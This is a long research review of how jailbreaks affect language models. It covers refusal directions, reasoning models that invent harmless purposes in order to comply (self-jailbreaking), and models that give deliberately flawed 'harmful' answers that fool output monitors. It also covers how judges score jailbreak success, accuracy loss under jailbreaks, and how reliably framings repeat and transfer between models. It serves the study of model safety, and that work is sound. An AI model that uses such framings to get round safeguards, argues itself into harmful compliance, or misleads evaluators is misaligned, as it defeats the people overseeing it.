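Persuasive framings left much of the model's harmfulness signal in place. A detector built on that signal in a Qwen model correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard classifier. Since the detector missed the other quarter, some framings probably change the harmfulness signal as well as whether the model refuses.

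Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked at moral judgement more broadly. In OLMo-3, a small open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, the representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and later training changed it only once. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent before chat training. Removing it ended the model's refusals on the test set but barely affected its moral judgements, whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

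Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the activation from one request into a closely matched one, to see which parts changed the reply. Copying more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about what a single direction for harm could produce. Most of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. This could explain how a model can label a request wrong and still not refuse it, but the main test covered only 42 pairs of requests on one model. In Llama, by contrast, refusal depended on moral content more broadly.

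### More than one refusal direction

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

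Steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused almost everything. The style of refusal varied by direction. For example, one produced brief expressions of confusion, and another produced reminders that the model isn't human.

In a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, removing the direction for any one of the 11 kinds of refusal turned at most 14% of refusals of harmful requests into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81% into answers. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core and that each adds its own features.

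Given these results, the toy example is too simple in one respect. A framing could lower a model's overall tendency to refuse, or it could remove one reason for refusing while leaving another in place. A short story might make the lock question seem less harmful, but the model could still refuse because it lacks the details of the lock. Joad and colleagues tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters and don't assume that much larger models work the same way.

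### Reasoning models that supply their own framing

Some reasoning models invent a harmless purpose that the user never mentioned. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in open models given extra training in reasoning about maths, science or code. When a request was plainly harmful, a model might assume in its reasoning that the user was a security professional, a curious student or a novelist, and then help. People use these same framings as workarounds.

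On 313 plainly harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. The judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 and the threshold was 2, so these rates may include fairly mild answers. Self-jailbreaking occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so many of them had some other cause.

The reasoning models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. Recognition and compliance therefore occurred in the same reply, which the research-integrity study had not shown.

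Yong and Bach then tested whether the invented excuses caused the compliance. They paused the model s1.1-7B after a sentence containing an excuse and regenerated the sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. They measured the model's internal scores for compliance and perceived harm. A sentence with an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed both scores by 0.2 or less. When they artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, the model refused more often.

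This can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal strong, because they measured the signal in the prompt, before any reply, while Yong and Bach followed it through the reasoning. A model could recognise the harm at first and then reach a more innocent interpretation during its reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) also found that reasoning models can recognise harm and that their safety failures come mainly from later steps in the reasoning.

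More reasoning is therefore not always safer, and the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which such models became much safer when researchers made them answer without reasoning. But in the research-integrity study, models refused more requests for misconduct when they first had to state whether the request involved any.

The excuses did not come directly from the training examples. Yong and Bach found none of the common excuse phrases in the s1.1 data, which consisted of about 1,000 problems in science, maths and similar subjects. They suggest that the training made the model more inclined to comply in general, and that the excuses then made harmful requests seem acceptable.

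Yong and Bach restored refusals in s1.1-7B by adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data and retraining from the same starting model. The retrained model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and did as well as before on maths and science. About 37% of its safe replies still contained an invented excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

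## When a reframed request is answered, is it the answer the user wanted?

The answer is often not the one the user wanted. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 330 replies to jailbreaks that GPT-4o mini had not refused, and only about 73 fully answered the original question. That share depends heavily on the method and the counting rule. Strong recent models also lose little accuracy when a jailbreak leaves the question in readable language.

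### Three outcomes behind "not refused"

A reply that doesn't refuse may meet the original request, meet a safer one, or fail to answer properly. Suppose a model refuses a direct question about how to pick a lock, and the user asks for a story scene instead, still hoping to learn the method. The user gets what they wanted if the burglar in the scene picks the lock correctly and in enough detail to follow.

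In another reply, a locksmith tells the burglar's victim why cheap locks are easy to open and what to buy instead. This is accurate and useful, but it answers a safer request than the one the user made. A different reply might have the burglar open the door by pushing every pin up as far as it will go. The scene reads well, but the method would fail because each pin has to stop at its own height.

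All three replies count as successes if the only measure is whether the model refused. The same would be true of the 263 explanations that Jordan obtained by rewriting requests for instructions, and of Kanke's labelled compliance, in which the user gets the debating trick along with its name.

Whether a reply succeeds also depends on the user. A novelist might be happy with a scene in which the method is wrong. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information honest users need is in chat models' replies. They paired 398 harmful-looking requests with benign purposes and wrote a checklist for each, averaging 18 pieces of information that would serve the purpose. The first replies of 14 models covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the items. When the request stated the purpose, the range was 25.1% to 72.1%.

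Stating the purpose roughly doubled the useful information on every model. GPT-5.4 rose from 31.4% to 63.2%, while its average harmfulness score barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.6 on a five-point scale. Even with the purpose stated, the best model left out more than a quarter of the items.

The team built the checklists from replies by five models, after removing anything that could help with misuse. The checklists therefore reflect what models tend to offer for a given purpose, which may differ from what a person would want. A high score also shows only that a reply met the benign request, not that it would have satisfied someone making the harmful request.

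The team also simulated longer conversations, counting an item as covered if any reply included it. GPT-5.4 covered 65.4% of the items when users explained themselves and 42.8% when they only objected, reworded the request or made small talk. Some models kept repeating earlier material instead of adding to it, and a refusal count would record each repetition as another success.

### How the judging rule changes the result

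Early jailbreak papers often counted any reply that wasn't an open refusal as a success. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and got mostly empty or incoherent replies.

They proposed a score that also takes account of the content:

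score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. A specific and convincing reply can still be wrong. For example, the scene with the wrong lock-picking method might get 4 out of 5 on both ratings, which rescales to 0.75 each and gives a score of 0.75.

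To test the score, Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 replies. Scoring the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases overrated them by 0.48 on average, almost half the scale, while the new score was only 0.01 too high. The phrase search also tended to rank jailbreak methods in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was -0.39), so methods it ranked highly often produced weak answers.

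The team then scored 37 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged above 0.5. Both used another model to reword the request, and one relied on persuasion. The team also noticed the greatest loss of quality with unusual encodings, so the low scores are poor evidence against readable framings in particular. Someone who tried every method on each request and kept the best reply would have scored 0.95.

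### How JailMeter filters a reply

A jailbreak can also fill a reply with irrelevant text, such as a character's small talk or a long disclaimer, which makes the reply harder to judge. JailMeter removes this text before deciding whether the reply answers the question. It uses several copies of a language model, each with its own task:

1. One copy splits the reply into chunks, keeping disclaimers, instructions and explanations apart.
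2. Another selects the chunks that help answer the original question.
3. Two more rate the selection from 0 to 1, one for relevance (how fully it answers the question) and one for conciseness (how little surplus text it contains).
4. JailMeter combines the ratings into a quality score. The selecting copy uses the feedback to revise its choice until the score stops rising or it reaches a set number of rounds.
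5. A final copy reads only the selection and decides whether it gives a complete answer to the original question.

The quality score is:

quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

The number β sets the penalty for surplus text. If β is 0.5, a selection with a relevance of 0.9 and a conciseness of 0.6 scores 0.7. Cutting surplus text to raise its conciseness to 0.9 would bring the score to 0.85.

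This process would remove the rain, the unpaid debts and the guilty conscience from the burglar's scene and keep the sentences about the pins. If only a scrape and a click were left, the reply would count as a failure, even though the model had not refused.

For their test set, Huang and colleagues applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini, and discarded replies that contained stock refusal phrases. They labelled 330 of the remaining replies by hand, counting a reply as a success only if it showed an understanding of the question and answered it completely, clearly and on topic. JailMeter matched all but nine of these labels (97.27%). A judge that rejected every reply would have matched about 78%, the share labelled as failures.

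Without filtering, the final copy agreed with 87.9% of the labels. One round of filtering raised this to 90.9%, so most of the improvement came from the repeated revisions.

The table compares JailMeter with judging rules from three earlier studies, all applied to the same set of replies. The success rates are calculated from the published precision and recall figures.

| Judging rule | Success rate it would report (%) | Agreement with human labels (%) |
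|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22 | – |
| Chu and colleagues | 92 | 29.1 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 42 | 69.4 |
| Souly and colleagues | 8 | 80.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | 22 | 97.3 |

The same jailbreaks could therefore appear to succeed almost always or hardly ever, depending on the scoring rule. Huang and colleagues think Chu's rule gives such a high rate because it tends to count affirmative replies as successes whether or not they answer the question. Souly's rule, by contrast, missed about three-quarters of the complete answers.

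The comparison favours JailMeter, because its designers also wrote the definition of success behind the labels. Some of the other rules measure harmfulness instead of success by that definition. All the rules in the table ran on GPT-4o mini, whereas Chu's team used GPT-4 Turbo and the past-tense study used GPT-4, so their rules may have worked better with their original models.

Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about the past-tense results. Only about 40% of the replies that Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rule accepted here were complete answers, so requiring complete answers might have lowered the success rates in their study.

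### Judges make mistakes too

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four established judge models did little better than chance on replies from jailbroken open models. Another automated judge had already marked all 6,642 of the human-labelled replies as harmful. That makes them unusually hard cases, so the result doesn't mean that judges are this poor at recognising an ordinary refusal. Agreement between judges didn't guarantee accuracy, since for some types of request they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

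The human labels in that study also followed a looser definition than JailMeter's. Labellers used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted a partial answer with heavy caveats as harmful. They also counted instructions that would not work, as long as the response was evidently an attempt to comply. A half-finished answer could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other, even if every labeller followed the rules.

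A judge's mistakes matter more when researchers try each request several times and count it as a success if any attempt works. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of failed replies and its mistakes are independent, a method that never works would appear to succeed on about 46% of requests after 20 attempts at each (1 − 0.97²⁰), compared with 3% after a single attempt.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a more careful judging method, which labels each reply by the substance of the whole text and ignores disclaimers and compliant-sounding openings. Its three automated evaluators together agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples.

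None of these rules reliably catches an answer that is complete, confident and wrong. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors or is harmless in practice. Every jailbreak monitor in the study that read only the output misclassified these replies, but the researchers could detect them from the models' internal activations. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within a model family, and more capable models produced more convincing false answers. A user who doesn't already know the answer would have trouble noticing the errors.

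### The jailbreak tax

Answers are easier to check when the questions are harmless and have known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used such questions to measure how much accuracy a model loses under a jailbreak. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary biology or maths questions, through either a standing instruction or further training. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers.

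They defined the loss, which they called the jailbreak tax, as:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusals or jailbreak − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without refusals or jailbreak

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answers. Suppose a model normally solves 80 of 100 maths problems. After it learns to refuse maths, a jailbreak gets it to attempt 50 of them, and it solves 30. Its accuracy under the jailbreak is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, so the tax is (80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%. The other 50 problems lower the jailbreak's success rate but don't affect the tax.

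Across the experiments, the loss in accuracy from jailbreaking ranged from almost nothing to 92%. A jailbreak's high success rate didn't predict a small loss. Telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse didn't reduce accuracy, which suggests that the jailbreak methods caused the losses, not teaching the model to refuse.

One of the methods that reduced accuracy the most used another model to rewrite the request repeatedly, with devices such as role-play, fictional scenarios and emotional appeals. Under this method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its accuracy on primary-school maths problems. It was also one of the two best-performing methods in the StrongREJECT tests, where the judge rated how convincing the answers were without checking them against a known solution.

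Repeated automatic rewriting, rather than fictional framing itself, may explain that result. Such rewriting can bury a problem under a lot of new material, even when the rewriter has instructions to leave the question alone. A person who adds one sentence about a novel changes the prompt much less.

The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewording maths problems around sinister subjects, which led it to refuse most of them. To check that the odd wording wasn't what made the problems hard, they wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could still solve. The largest loss of accuracy was 26%. This is probably a better guide to a commercial chatbot than the losses on Llama, although it is still a test of maths.

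### Newer models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in larger Llama models. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a clear decline in this loss across Anthropic's models. The team, which works at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences. The average loss fell from 33.1% of normal accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

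The table shows accuracy in percent without a jailbreak and averaged across the jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity-related knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
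| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from the DNA cloning questions, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Without them, its average loss would be 3.5%. Cloning questions are long and require several steps of reasoning, and the jailbreaks that encode their text made them much longer.

The type of jailbreak matters even more for framing workarounds. Nineteen of the 28 methods used ciphers, which a model has to decode before it can start on the question, and Haiku often failed to decode them. Role-play and other methods without ciphers generally lowered the performance of the models above Haiku by only single-digit percentages, although one method framed as an official exercise lowered it by 10% to 14% in a further comparison.

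The loss also tended to rise with the amount of added text, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across all 28 methods and a similar one among the nine without ciphers. Some methods added thousands of tokens. A typical framing workaround adds a sentence or two, so it probably causes very little loss on a strong model, although the study didn't test such short framings separately.

Differences in method may explain why the two studies disagree about larger models. Zhu and colleagues inserted the question into fixed templates, so no other model could garble it, and scored each jailbreak by its best result across ten ways of prompting for an answer. Nikolić and colleagues compared models of different sizes from a single generation, none of which had the extended reasoning that helped Opus 4.6. Without that reasoning, Opus 4.6 lost about 11%, about as much as the older Opus 4.5.

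Multiple-choice tests could make the loss look smaller than it would be in ordinary use, where people don't usually supply a list of possible answers. A model that misunderstands the question can still guess the right option. In the two-step prompts, the model also received the options in plain text, even when a cipher concealed the question.

Jailbreaks reduced performance much more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals did open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, and all but one caused a double-digit loss, including those without ciphers. Zhu and colleagues caution that they had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and that a determined attacker might do better. The result gives reason to expect larger losses on long tasks, but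 it is weak evidence about what happens when someone puts one question in a story.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers that a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers less accurate. The advice is more credible because it comes from a developer that would benefit if jailbreaks did reduce accuracy. But the study covers only Claude models, and it used harmless questions, which would not reveal a model that gives false answers specifically to harmful requests.

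Poor answers are therefore a weak reason to call framing workarounds unreliable, and they are becoming a weaker one. A user may still get a vague scene or a safer explanation, but if the framing is readable and the model is strong, the cause is more likely to be which request the model answered than a loss of ability.

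## Does a framing that worked once work again?

A framing that gets an answer once may fail when the user sends the same prompt again. It becomes less reliable if the surrounding instructions change or the user switches models. However, a small share of jailbreak prompts works almost every time on many models, so developers can't assume that a successful framing was a fluke.

### The same prompt, sent again

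A chat model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice:

probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ temperature) over all tokens

The exponential function, exp, makes higher scores count for much more, and a low temperature exaggerates this. Suppose a model can start its reply to the lock question only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and picks "Sorry" 70% of the time at temperature 1. It would pick "Sorry" 84% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost always near 0. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the first word can determine whether the user gets a refusal or an explanation of the pins.

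In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response changes when the same request is repeated. He sent 876 harmful requests, without any framing, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's sequence of random choices). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

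Some of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. The average share of requests with a change falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as full ones, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

Raising the temperature made the models less consistent. Across five replies, the label changed for an average of 19.4% of requests at temperature 1, compared with 7.8% at temperature 0. The models also gave the fewest full answers at temperature 1, possibly because their replies were less coherent.

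At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the replies should be identical. In practice, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is that a graphics processor rounds after each addition, and the order in which it adds numbers can vary from run to run. The resulting small differences can change which token ranks first when two scores are almost equal. The judge also gave different labels to identical replies, which accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0.

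Replies varied most where the rules were unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared the most common label. By that measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Requests of several sentences tended to be less stable, and requests with obviously alarming words more stable, though both correlations were weak (-0.21 and 0.18). Framing usually adds sentences and can replace alarming words, so replies to reframed requests may vary more than the replies Larsen measured.

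Some actual jailbreak prompts can also succeed on one attempt and fail on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each of the resulting prompts on 20 open models. They scored the replies using the StrongREJECT judge of Souly and colleagues. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (a fully harmful reply). For most prompts, the score did not change. The methods included ciphers and gibberish suffixes as well as role-play and persuasion, so the share for readable framings alone could differ.

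### Why users and developers see different risks

If a framing gets the lock question answered in 30% of replies, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If a novelist needs answers to five questions about locks, each with the same 30% chance, the chance that the model answers all five on the first try is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

| Chance of an answer per reply (%) | At least one answer in ten tries (%) | Five questions all answered at first asking (%) |
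|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 97 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 99.99 | 7.8 |
| 90 | over 99.99 | 59 |

The novelist would find a framing that works 30% of the time very unreliable, needing about 17 tries on average to get all five answers (5 ÷ 0.3). If the novelist asked each question once, even a framing that works 90% of the time would fail on at least one of the five about 40% of the time. For a developer, the 30% framing is still a serious weakness, because a person looking for one harmful answer needs only one success, and nearly everyone willing to try ten times would get it.

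The independence assumption is reasonable if the user sends the same text each time in a new conversation and the developer doesn't change the model in between. It is much weaker if the user repeats the question in the same chat, where the earlier refusal can affect the next reply.

An average can also combine very different questions. A 30% success rate could mean that the framing always works for three questions in ten and never for the other seven. Asking again would then make no difference, so ten tries would still succeed for only 30% of the questions, not 97%.

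Larsen's results fall between these two cases. He tested 3,504 combinations of a request and a model, and only 454 produced at least one full answer in 20 replies. For those 454, the median expected number of tries before the first full answer was two. The models therefore refused most requests consistently and answered a minority fairly readily. Repetition is a real risk for that minority, but applying the average rate to every request would greatly overstate the risk.

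These patterns also affect how many replies a safety test needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched the majority of five for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models*, Luo and Gowda (2026) tested several small models with up to five replies per prompt. They found that a single reply underestimated how often a model could produce harmful output, and that about three replies revealed most of what five did.

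Three replies may be enough to reveal common failures but not rare ones. A failure with a 30% chance of occurring in each reply will appear at least once in three replies 66% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it will appear only 3% of the time in three replies, but 63% of the time in 100. A test limited to five replies would miss most of these rare failures, so it can't show that further sampling adds little. Luo and Gowda also labelled replies with simple rules, which makes their exact rates less certain than the general pattern.

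### The same prompt in another context

Companies often build products on another developer's model and add their own system message, such as an instruction to act as a maths tutor. Users usually can't see this message. Someone who reuses a framing in another app may therefore be sending it to the same model under different instructions.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of those instructions. They used three automated jailbreak methods to prepare prompts for 50 harmful requests on seven open models with no system message. They then sent the same prompts with one of five system messages added, each describing a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable, without mentioning safety. They set the temperature to 0, which removed most of the random variation.

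In the most extreme case, the conscientious personality raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% without a system message to 58%. In another, one of the personalities lowered the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. At least one personality raised the success rate above the default for 18 of the 21 combinations of model and jailbreak method. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every request under every personality.

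These are the largest changes among many comparisons, and some models hardly changed. With the method that produced the 58% result, success rates on Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Vicuna stayed between 90% and 100% whatever the system message. No personality was consistently safer or riskier. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious description raised one method's success rate by 56 points and another's by 4, and did not change the third's. The method with the 4-point rise is the closest of the three to a framing workaround because it rewords requests in ordinary language. The largest shifts may therefore be weak evidence of what happens when someone adds a sentence about a class or a novel.

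Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 role instructions that people had shared online, in a setting where the default success rate was 14%. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. The test used 50 requests, so a 10-point fall is only five requests, and the smaller changes are much less certain than the largest.

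Both the wording and the meaning of the system message mattered. The team had a model write ten paraphrases of each personality description and tested them on Llama 2 13B with one jailbreak method. The ranking of the five personalities stayed the same, which suggests the meaning had a consistent effect in this setting. But for every personality, the jailbreak's average success rate was 6 to 17 points higher with the paraphrases than with the original wording. A company that reworded its system message without changing its meaning could therefore change how well a jailbreak worked.

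The researchers also examined a direction inside the model that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The average projection onto this direction had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate across the default and the five personalities. For the shared role instructions, the correlation was 0.61. This fits the idea that context moves a prompt towards or away from refusal before the reply starts, but the researchers didn't test whether altering the projection changed the replies.

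A test without a system message can also make two models look equally safe when they aren't. With one method, the default success rate was 88% on Llama 3 8B and 90% on Llama 3.1 8B. Across the five personalities, it ranged from 72% to 84% on Llama 3 8B and from 38% to 86% on Llama 3.1 8B. The models are fairly old and the prompts came from automated methods, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. But they show that a success rate applies to a particular combination of prompt, model and instructions.

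### Another training run

Chang and colleagues compared 150 small models and found that which jailbreaks work on a model depends heavily on its pretraining run. Researchers can't easily check this on commercial chatbots, because a developer normally releases one trained model rather than several copies from separate training runs.

Chang and colleagues started with 25 training datasets. For each dataset, they took three one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on it with different random seeds. The seed set the model's initial weights and the order of its pretraining data. The team then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

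Each model replied 20 times to every jailbreak prompt. A prompt's success rate on a model was the share of replies that weren't refusals, and a model's vulnerability profile was the set of its success rates across all the prompts. The correlation between two models' profiles measures how much the prompts that worked better on one also tended to work better on the other.

With only 20 replies per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models from reaching a correlation of 1. The team corrected for this:

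corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first profile × reliability of the second)

A profile's reliability is how well it would agree with a second profile of the same model based on 20 new replies. In one group of twelve models, profiles from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, and their reliabilities were about 0.945. Dividing 0.930 by 0.945 gives 0.984, the same as the average over all 25 data collections.

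The table compares pairs of models by what they had in common.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Best template stays best (%) | Prompt dependable on one is dependable on the other (%) | Loss of success for the most effective prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 67 | 75.0 | 0.6 |
| Data only | 0.811 | 27 | 60.9 | 6.9 |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 58.7 | 8.1 |

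As with the correlations, most of the drop in the other columns comes from the pretraining run. The data mattered more for how often the models failed to refuse overall, where it explained about half of the variation between models.

The seed made little difference. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. Profiles from these three runs had an average correlation of only 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the 0.984 for a shared run. In a shorter test, two runs from the same seed already differed after the first training step, probably because of the same kind of rounding that makes replies vary at temperature 0. Such differences grow during training until the result is effectively a different model.

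Many of the prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 human-written jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of comparisons with a model from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of comparisons with a model from another run on the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on the first model, the order reversed on 25.3% of models from another run, compared with 2.2% from the same run.

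A template can lose first place and still work. The last column of the table follows the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model. Their average success rate fell by only about 7% on a model from another run. If several templates are almost equally effective, a small change can put a different one first without lowering success rates much. A user who copied a strong template would usually lose little, but a researcher trying to identify the strongest one could easily get the wrong answer.

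Some prompts were dependable on every model in a group. In the group of twelve models trained on the same data, 4.7% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on all of them, and another 6.7% worked at most one time in ten on any of them. But the twelve models came from only three pretraining runs. The share of dependable prompts was also smaller in larger groups, and only 0.4% of prompts, about a dozen, worked at least nine times in ten on all 150 models.

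Complete reversals were rare too. When two models came from different training runs on the same data, only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one and at most 10% of the time on the other. A new run usually makes a prompt somewhat more or less effective.

Changing the safety training had a larger effect than a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in some models' supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections. For models from the same pretraining run, the correlation between the two kinds of safety training was only 0.558, and the average success rate on the main group fell from 49% to 25%.

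That drop in correlation came almost entirely from one source of prompts, where the correlation was 0.390. The original safety data included examples from the same source, so replacing that data probably changed how the models handled prompts of that type. For templates written by people, the correlation was still 0.821. How much the pretraining run matters therefore depends on keeping the safety training the same, which developers seldom do from one release to the next.

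The judge also missed many refusals, so the absolute success rates are too high. The average jailbreak prompt succeeded 53% of the time by the judge's labels, but a check against human labels suggested a rate closer to 28%. The 4.7% share of dependable prompts could therefore be an overestimate. The main comparison is more reliable, because profiles from the same run were also more alike under human labels in a sample of replies from four models.

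A billion parameters is tiny by current standards. The gap between shared and separate runs also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and it was slightly smaller at a billion. Three sizes in such a narrow range aren't enough to tell whether it would shrink much further in a commercial model. Pretraining a large model several times to compare the results would be very expensive, so nobody outside the large developers is likely to settle the question soon.

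### From one model to another

A user who tries a framing on a different chatbot changes the model's size, training data and safety training together. Chang and colleagues give a rough indication of how much this matters by comparing their 150 models with a model of the same size from the research institute Ai2, whose safety training they had largely copied. The average correlation was 0.636, clearly below the 0.779 for two of their own models trained on different data.

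Early jailbreak research often reported much easier transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites adversarial suffixes made for the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, which succeeded over 45% of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4 and over 85% on GPT-3.5. It also describes a prompt made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that also worked on a 125-million-parameter model. But suffixes are a different kind of jailbreak from readable framings, and Claude 1 and GPT-4 date from 2023.

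Angell and colleagues tested whether a prompt's average score on one model predicted its success on another, for every pair of their 20 open models. They counted a prompt as successful on the second model if the best of ten replies scored at least 0.5. A prompt that worked consistently on the first model was more likely to work on the second, especially when the two models were similar.

To measure similarity, the team gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activation at the end of each one. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how far the two models' lists overlapped:

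similarity = neighbours on both lists ÷ neighbours on at least one list

If the lists for a prompt share 50 neighbours, they contain 150 different neighbours in total, so the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. The team added up these counts over all the prompts. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

Prediction was never poor for the most similar pairs of models. For less similar pairs, it ranged from good to poor, so low similarity didn't guarantee that a jailbreak would fail to transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models too.

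Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate the harmless replies of three others. This made each pair more similar and increased the transfer of jailbreaks, even though the imitating models had never seen the others' replies to harmful requests. Similarity therefore seems to contribute to transfer, although the training could also have changed the models in other ways. The team concludes that jailbreaks exploit similarities in how the models represent text, not just separate gaps in each model's safety training.

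Chang and colleagues asked a different question from Angell and colleagues, who looked at whether strong prompts tend to carry over. In Chang's study, strong prompts did carry over, with a loss of only 7% to 8%. Even models trained on the same data differed in which jailbreaks worked, which seems to contradict Angell's results, but the differences were mostly in the exact ranking of templates and in prompts of middling strength.

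Broad patterns can carry over better than individual prompts. The effects of the conditional and of the seven persuasion principles did, but some effects, such as that of asking for less after a refusal, reverse between model families.

An ordinary user probably can't predict which of these will happen. Angell and colleagues' method needs ten scored replies to each prompt from one model and the internal activations of both models, which users of commercial chatbots can't see. A user who has seen a framing work once has one reply from one model, and it could have come from a prompt that works 90% of the time or one that works 10%.

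## How long do workarounds last once developers and red teams respond?

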